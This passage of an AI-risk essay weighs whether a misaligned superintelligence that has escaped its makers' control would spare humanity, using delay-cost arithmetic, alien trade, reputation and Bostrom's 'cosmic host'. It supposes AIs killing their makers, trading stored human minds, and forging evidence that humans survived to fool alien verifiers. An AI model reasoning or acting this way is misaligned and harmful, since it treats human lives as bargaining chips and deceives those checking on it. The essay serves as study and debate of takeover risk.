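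In a local war, a late start might not change the odds. The border is where the two sides meet, so both reach it at the same time. A delay moves the border, but the late side's colonies there are no younger than the ones they face.

A delay could change the odds of winning a war if the outcome depended on everything each side had accumulated. Suppose two civilizations go to war when they meet after 200 million years, and the odds of winning equal the ratio of their territories raised to the tenth power, as in the earlier example of AIs at war on Earth. A civilization that started a month late would lose about 6 billionths of what it could expect to win. The same assumption gave a loss of 28% on Earth. The loss against aliens may well be even smaller than 6 billionths, since most of a civilization's resources would be hundreds of millions of light-years from the fighting.

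Suppose instead that the larger civilization always wins and takes everything. Civilizations that evolved separately would almost never be so evenly matched that a month's delay would change the winner. If the rival could have started at any time in a 100-million-year window, the chance that a month would change which one was larger is less than one in a billion. An AI that did not know its rival's starting date would therefore lose less than two billionths of its expected winnings by waiting a month.

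#### Unique prizes

Some resources may be impossible to divide. For example, two civilizations might both want an especially rich cluster of galaxies, and whichever arrived first might be able to keep the other out. In that case, the AI would lose the whole cluster if a delay made it arrive second, and nothing otherwise.

Uncertainty about starting dates makes a delay unlikely to matter here too. A month's delay matters only if the AI would otherwise have arrived less than a month before its rival. If the difference in arrival times could be anything within a 100-million-year range, the chance of that is again less than one in a billion. Even an AI that valued the cluster as much as everything else combined would still have little reason to hurry.

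Hanson and colleagues mention the stranger possibility that a civilization might trigger vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light and in effect destroy the universe. No civilization could defend its territory against that. An AI that started a month late would lose one month of growth out of the millions of years it had before the destruction arrived. If it had 200 million years and used its resources as it acquired them, the loss would be about two billionths.

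#### Being trapped

A civilization with two visible neighbours may be unable to reach its maximum distance in any direction, which Olson calls being trapped. If both neighbours are 3 billion light-years away, at right angles to each other in the sky, and the civilization sees both just starting to expand, it is trapped at any speed above 76% of light speed.

Being surrounded by other civilizations can greatly reduce how much territory a civilization gets, but a short delay adds little to that loss. If frontiers were closing in from every side, at the distance of the neighbour in the table whose probes travel at 90% of light speed, they would meet the late starter's own frontier in about 170 million years. A further year's delay would lose it 9 billionths of its territory, and a month's delay less than one billionth.

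At 99% of light speed, those frontiers would be only 30 million light-years away. A month's delay would then lose about 8 billionths, which would deter an AI with a motive of one billionth but not one with a motive of a millionth.

#### Much closer rivals

A month's delay would most clearly matter if the aliens were very close. The next table uses the formula for neighbours on every side.

| Fraction lost by a one-month delay | Time until the frontiers meet |
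|---|---|
| A billionth | 125 million years |
| A millionth | 125,000 years |
| A thousandth | 125 years |

A month's delay would lose the AI a millionth of its territory only if the nearest aliens were no more than about 250,000 light-years away, much closer than the Andromeda galaxy. The AI would lose a thousandth only if they were among the nearer stars of the Milky Way.

Hanson and colleagues give the distribution of meeting times for two versions of their model. The first meeting has a 1% chance of coming within 19 million years if civilizations expand at half of light speed, and within 6 million years if they expand at three-quarters of light speed and there are more hard steps. In the faster version, an AI that delayed by a month would lose about 21 billionths of its territory if the frontiers met after 6 million years, and more if they met sooner. If the chance of an early meeting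 is proportional to the time allowed, the chance of one within 125,000 years is about one in 5,000.

Quiet aliens could be closer than this suggests, since our not seeing any aliens is little evidence against quiet ones. But if they had been common and expanding for long, they would probably have reached Earth already. For such aliens to be close but not yet here, the AI would have to appear just before they arrived, in the last fraction of a percent of the billions of years that Earth has been available to them.

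Such cases also matter less to an AI that values each extra galaxy as much as the last. If it met its neighbours after 6 million years instead of 200 million, it would have less than a thirty-thousandth as much territory, so it would have very little to protect. An AI that didn't know how close its rivals were would do better to plan for the cases in which they are far away, because it could win a lot more territory in those cases. A month's delay also matters least when rivals are far away.

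### Why rivals in one solar system are different

The same rule makes delay far more damaging when rivals start close together. Here is the fraction an AI would lose to a rival by starting a month late if both spread at nearly light speed and whoever arrived first kept what it found.

| Distance between the two starting points | Delay divided by travel time |
|---|---|
| A billion light-years | 0.08 billionths |
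| 100,000 light-years, about the width of the Milky Way | 0.8 millionths |
| 4.2 light-years, the distance to the nearest star | 2% |
| The same planet | More than 100% |

The second row agrees with the earlier result for two AIs from the solar system that divide a distant galaxy between them.

The rule does not apply to the last row. Olson's formula requires the second civilization to start before the first reaches its home, and two AIs on the same planet do not meet that condition. Light crosses Earth in a fraction of a second, so a rival that could expand at that speed would have taken everything long before the month was over.

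In practice, an AI on Earth could not take over the solar system at light speed, because it would first have to build the machines to do so. The relevant time is how long its industry takes to double. In the growth race between two equal AIs, the slower one lost about 0.35 times the delay divided by the doubling time. The rule for aliens has the same form, but it divides the delay by hundreds of millions of years instead of a year or a month. If industry doubles every year, the slower AI would lose over 40 million times as much from a one-month pause as it would if its only competitors were alien neighbours on every side that it would meet in 200 million years.

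An alien AI's industry might double just as fast, but it would soon use up the material within reach and could then grow only as fast as its probes travelled. If industry doubles every week, a month's head start makes one side's industry twenty times larger than the other's while both are growing at home. Once each has filled a region hundreds of millions of light-years across, the same head start adds one light-month to the radius of the leader's region.

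The difference is even larger for an impatient AI. It would hardly care if aliens took galaxies that it would need 200 million years to reach, but it would care a great deal about a rival AI that could take the Sun's energy next year.

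## Whether aliens would also give an AI reasons to spare humanity

Aliens who competed with an AI for galaxies might also reward it for sparing its makers, or punish it for killing them. This could give even an AI with no regard for people a motive to keep them alive. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lists trade with aliens the AI eventually meets as one possible source of a small motive to spare humanity. He also includes deals with beings the AI could reason about but never meet. A commenter later asked how much of his confidence in such small motives came from trade and how much from AIs' own preferences. He guessed 60% from trade and 40% from preferences, but wasn't sure.

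### Selling people or stored minds

Suppose an alien civilization cares about the survival of intelligent species. When its frontier meets the AI's, it offers the AI some of its galaxies in return for living humans, or for a promise to keep them safe. An AI that expected such an offer might spare humanity and accept a short delay at the start of its expansion so that it could make the trade later. The aliens wouldn't have to be the AI's neighbours, since they could make the offer through another civilization that traded with it.

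Christiano's comments under *But why would the AI kill us?* give some reason to think aliens would give up resources to have humanity spared. He listed helping aliens among the goals to which human societies would devote much more than a trillionth of their resources. Another commenter asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI itself to want humans in a zoo, then suggested that there may be many alien civilizations and that some might care even if the average one did not.

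Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. But he said that people who ask why an AI would kill them usually want to know why it wouldn't leave them alone, trade with them or care about them, and that selling their brain states is none of these. Another commenter called relying on helpful aliens a way of giving up, because the outcome hardly depends on anything people do now. That is a good reason not to plan on a rescue, but it doesn't affect whether aliens would pay.

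A commenter on Greenblatt's notes doubted that aliens would give an AI reasons to spare humanity. The commenter argued that aliens would need more than general kindness. They would have to mind the loss of humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings somewhere else could not make up for it. The commenter gave a 5% to 10% chance that dealings with aliens would make an AI care about keeping people alive. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that a buyer pays a high price for something only if nobody offers it for less. This supports the objection, because aliens who simply wanted more happy beings could create them at home.

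Even aliens who wanted humans might accept stored minds, which would take fewer of the AI's resources than an intact Earth and would change less over time. In the grabby aliens model, the AI might not meet anyone for 200 million years or more. The first mammals appeared roughly that long ago, so people left to themselves might no longer be human by the time a buyer arrived. With stored data, the AI could make new people on request. If several AIs left Earth with copies of the same minds, they could undercut one another until the price was close to the cost of copying.

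A participant in an online discussion argued that stored minds would also appeal to buyers other than altruists, such as curious zookeepers. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that those people considered nearly as bad as death. But sparing living people would earn the AI more only if some buyer insisted that it had never killed them and could verify this.

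### A reputation for restraint

An AI might also spare humanity to look trustworthy. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) gives the fullest version of this argument. An expanding AI would not know whether it would meet a stronger civilization. If it did, that civilization would want to know how the AI behaved towards anyone weaker than itself, and the AI's treatment of its makers would be good evidence. If the AI had killed them, the civilization might attack it or exclude it from alliances. An AI that was unsure whether this would happen would have a reason to wait, since it could kill people later but could not undo killing them.

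Several writers have addressed such arguments directly to future AIs. proto.life's *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious AI* (2021) describes a regularly updated letter by the researcher Alexey Turchin, which includes a "great universal deal" meant to encourage cooperation. Chakrabarti (2025), in *Epistle to the Successor*, updates a similar letter from 2023. He tells the AI that even a small chance of meeting aliens justifies using the few resources needed to keep people alive, and that aliens may already know about humanity from decades of radio signals.

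*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes a broadcast asking aliens to treat an AI better if it has treated its makers well. It suggests aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, because the AI would have to wait about five million years to be sure that nobody there had answered. One reader objected that the signal would need too much energy to reach that far. A supporter replied that the message was really meant for the AI on Earth, and compared it to shouting out of an open window when there is a killer in the room. The person shouting doesn't know whether the police are outside, but hopes the killer will hesitate. But a superintelligence could work out for itself what aliens might do, so the broadcast would add little unless aliens were likely to receive it and comply.

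#### What aliens could learn from it

Sparing Earth may take too few resources to show aliens that an AI is trustworthy. Suppose its neighbours' trust would be worth a millionth of the AI's resources. A ruthless AI would then spare Earth as readily as a kind one, because it would give up only about a billionth of its resources and gain a thousand times as much. Aliens who understood this would learn little from finding humans alive, but they might learn more from finding them dead, since the AI would have refused to give up even that tiny share to look trustworthy.

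An AI could send a clearer signal by giving people far more than they needed to survive. It would also have a convincing record if it had given up several percent of its resources to spare Earth during a close race with another AI. Few AIs would give up that much for a reputation they might never use.

Aliens would also have trouble checking whether an AI had spared humanity. *What can we say about the cosmic host* points out that civilizations may meet only at their borders and be unable to verify what happens deep inside each other's territory. Earth could be hundreds of millions of light-years from the border. An AI might kill everyone and forge evidence that they survived, or keep people alive in misery and make them look content. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* says it has no strong answer to this problem. If aliens expected forgeries, they would ignore the evidence, and the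 AI would gain nothing from them by keeping real people alive.

Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that AIs could inspect each other's minds. Aliens could then find out directly whether an AI would keep a promise, so its past treatment of humans would matter much less. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* replies that an AI might not dare to let a possibly more advanced stranger inspect its mind, because that would expose its weaknesses. That seems right for a first meeting, but two civilizations that shared a border for billions of years would have a long time to find a safe way to do it.

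An AI that expects other AIs to reason as it does could take its own decision to spare its makers as a sign that the others will show similar restraint. According to the essay, the case for sparing people is strongest for AIs that think this way and weakest for those that consider only what their actions cause. But the same kind of reasoning can also favour killing, because an AI that treats its choices as evidence about itself might conclude that ruthlessness is a sign of the sort of AI that survives.

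### Norms among stronger powers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that one or more very powerful beings, which he calls the cosmic host, probably exist and may have norms that a superintelligence should respect. They might be advanced civilizations, other superintelligences, gods, or whoever runs the simulation if our world is one. The host may care about what happens in places it doesn't control. An AI that is out of the host's reach now could come within reach later, for instance by meeting a more advanced civilization, so it has a prudential reason to behave well in the meantime. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working out what the norms are.

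Most of his reasons for thinking that a host exists involve beings an AI couldn't trade with, such as simulators, or beings in other universes or in parts of an infinite universe too far away to reach. He thinks it is "very far from certain", and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains other civilizations. An AI might still care about hosts it could never meet, but it could not expect them to give it a galaxy.

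Bostrom also says very little about what the norms would be, and he doesn't claim they would protect the species that built an AI. He warns against insisting that human norms must prevail. He describes a case in which the host would prefer a misaligned AI. If AIs that escape their makers' control generally end up with the same goal, and the host consists mostly of such AIs, it may welcome another one. Such a host would be unlikely to punish an AI for killing its makers, since many of its members might have done the same.

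### How large a payment would have to be

Let *p* be the chance that sparing Earth brings a payment the AI would not get otherwise, and let *s* be the size of that payment as a fraction of the AI's eventual resources. If stored minds would earn something too, *s* is only the extra that aliens would pay for sparing Earth. An AI with no other reason to spare Earth would do so if

*p* × *s* > *L*(*T*)

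where *L*(*T*) is again the delay cost, around a billionth for a one-year delay with alien neighbours.

| Chance of payment | Payment needed to make up for a month | Payment needed to make up for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.08 billionths | 1 billionth |
| 1% | 8 billionths | 100 billionths |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 millionths | 10 millionths |
| 1 in a million | 80 millionths | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 8% | Everything |

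For example, suppose an AI will eventually control a million galaxies of 100 billion stars each, and sparing Earth delays it by a year, which loses it about 100 million stars. A participant in an online discussion put the chance of meeting aliens at about 10% and the chance that preserved humans would then make a difference at another 10%, which gives a *p* of 1%. The aliens would therefore have to give the AI 10 billion stars. If they had as much territory as the AI, this would be a ten-millionth of it. The same fraction of humanity's income is about $10 million a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wild animals.

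So aliens would not have to be extraordinarily generous, but they would have to give much more than the trillionth that Christiano used as his benchmark. A trillionth of a million galaxies is only 100,000 stars. Even an AI that was certain to receive those stars would wait less than nine hours for them.

The participant who suggested the two 10% figures thought that preserving humans might save the AI from destruction. A 1% chance of avoiding the loss of everything would be worth ten million times what the AI would lose by waiting a year. So an AI's decision could depend more on whether stronger aliens would attack it for killing humans than on whether aliens would pay for them.

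#### Late payment

The payment might arrive a billion years after the delay. A perfectly patient AI would not mind, but very little impatience is enough to change the result. A discount rate of about 0.7 billionths a year would halve the value to the AI of a payment due in a billion years, and would also add about 0.7 billionths to its loss from a year's delay. At Greenblatt's threshold of a millionth per month, even a payment due in 200 million years would be worth essentially nothing.

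#### Races on Earth

Payments from aliens would rarely persuade an AI to fall behind a rival on Earth. With a one-year doubling time, an AI that paused for a month would lose 2.9% of everything it would otherwise own. If aliens had a 10% chance of paying, they would have to offer nearly a third of that total to make up for the loss. Even a 1% chance of saving itself from destruction would not justify the pause, though it might lead both AIs to want a treaty.

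### Why nobody can tell which effect is larger

Aliens make humanity safer only if the expected payment, *p* × *s*, is larger than the loss they add, which is between half a billionth and several billionths for a one-year delay. In the example, lowering the chance of payment from 1% to 0.1% would make the total effect harmful. Nobody knows *p* or *s* even to within a factor of a million.

Greenblatt mentions that trade with aliens might instead give an AI a motive to kill people or do something equally bad to them, perhaps to carry out a threat against someone who cared about them. He considers this unlikely, because it is unclear why anyone would care about killing such a powerless group. Indifference seems more likely. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* suggests that humans might matter to powerful AIs only as much as animals matter in diplomacy. Animals play an extremely limited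 part there, though Australia, for example, has opposed Japanese whaling.

Kind aliens may also be rarer in the cases where people need them. If humanity loses control of its AI because alignment is very hard, most other civilizations have probably lost control of theirs too, and those AIs might own most of the territory nearby. Greenblatt thinks there could still be aliens more competent than humans, or AIs that care slightly, and that even a tiny fraction of them could be enough if they spent a fair part of their resources on getting humanity spared. That depends on how large the territories are and how much of them kind aliens hold. In the grabby aliens model, an AI would have only a modest number of neighbours, and perhaps none of them would care.

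Evidence from Earth doesn't settle what aliens would value. *What can we say about the cosmic host* expresses doubt that advanced minds would converge on shared values, or even on human-like reasoning. It cites the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, who considers human intelligence a recent product of a single evolutionary line and points out that octopuses, which also have dexterous limbs, never developed comparable technology. Humans, the only technological species anyone has studied, protect some weaker animals and farm others by the billion.
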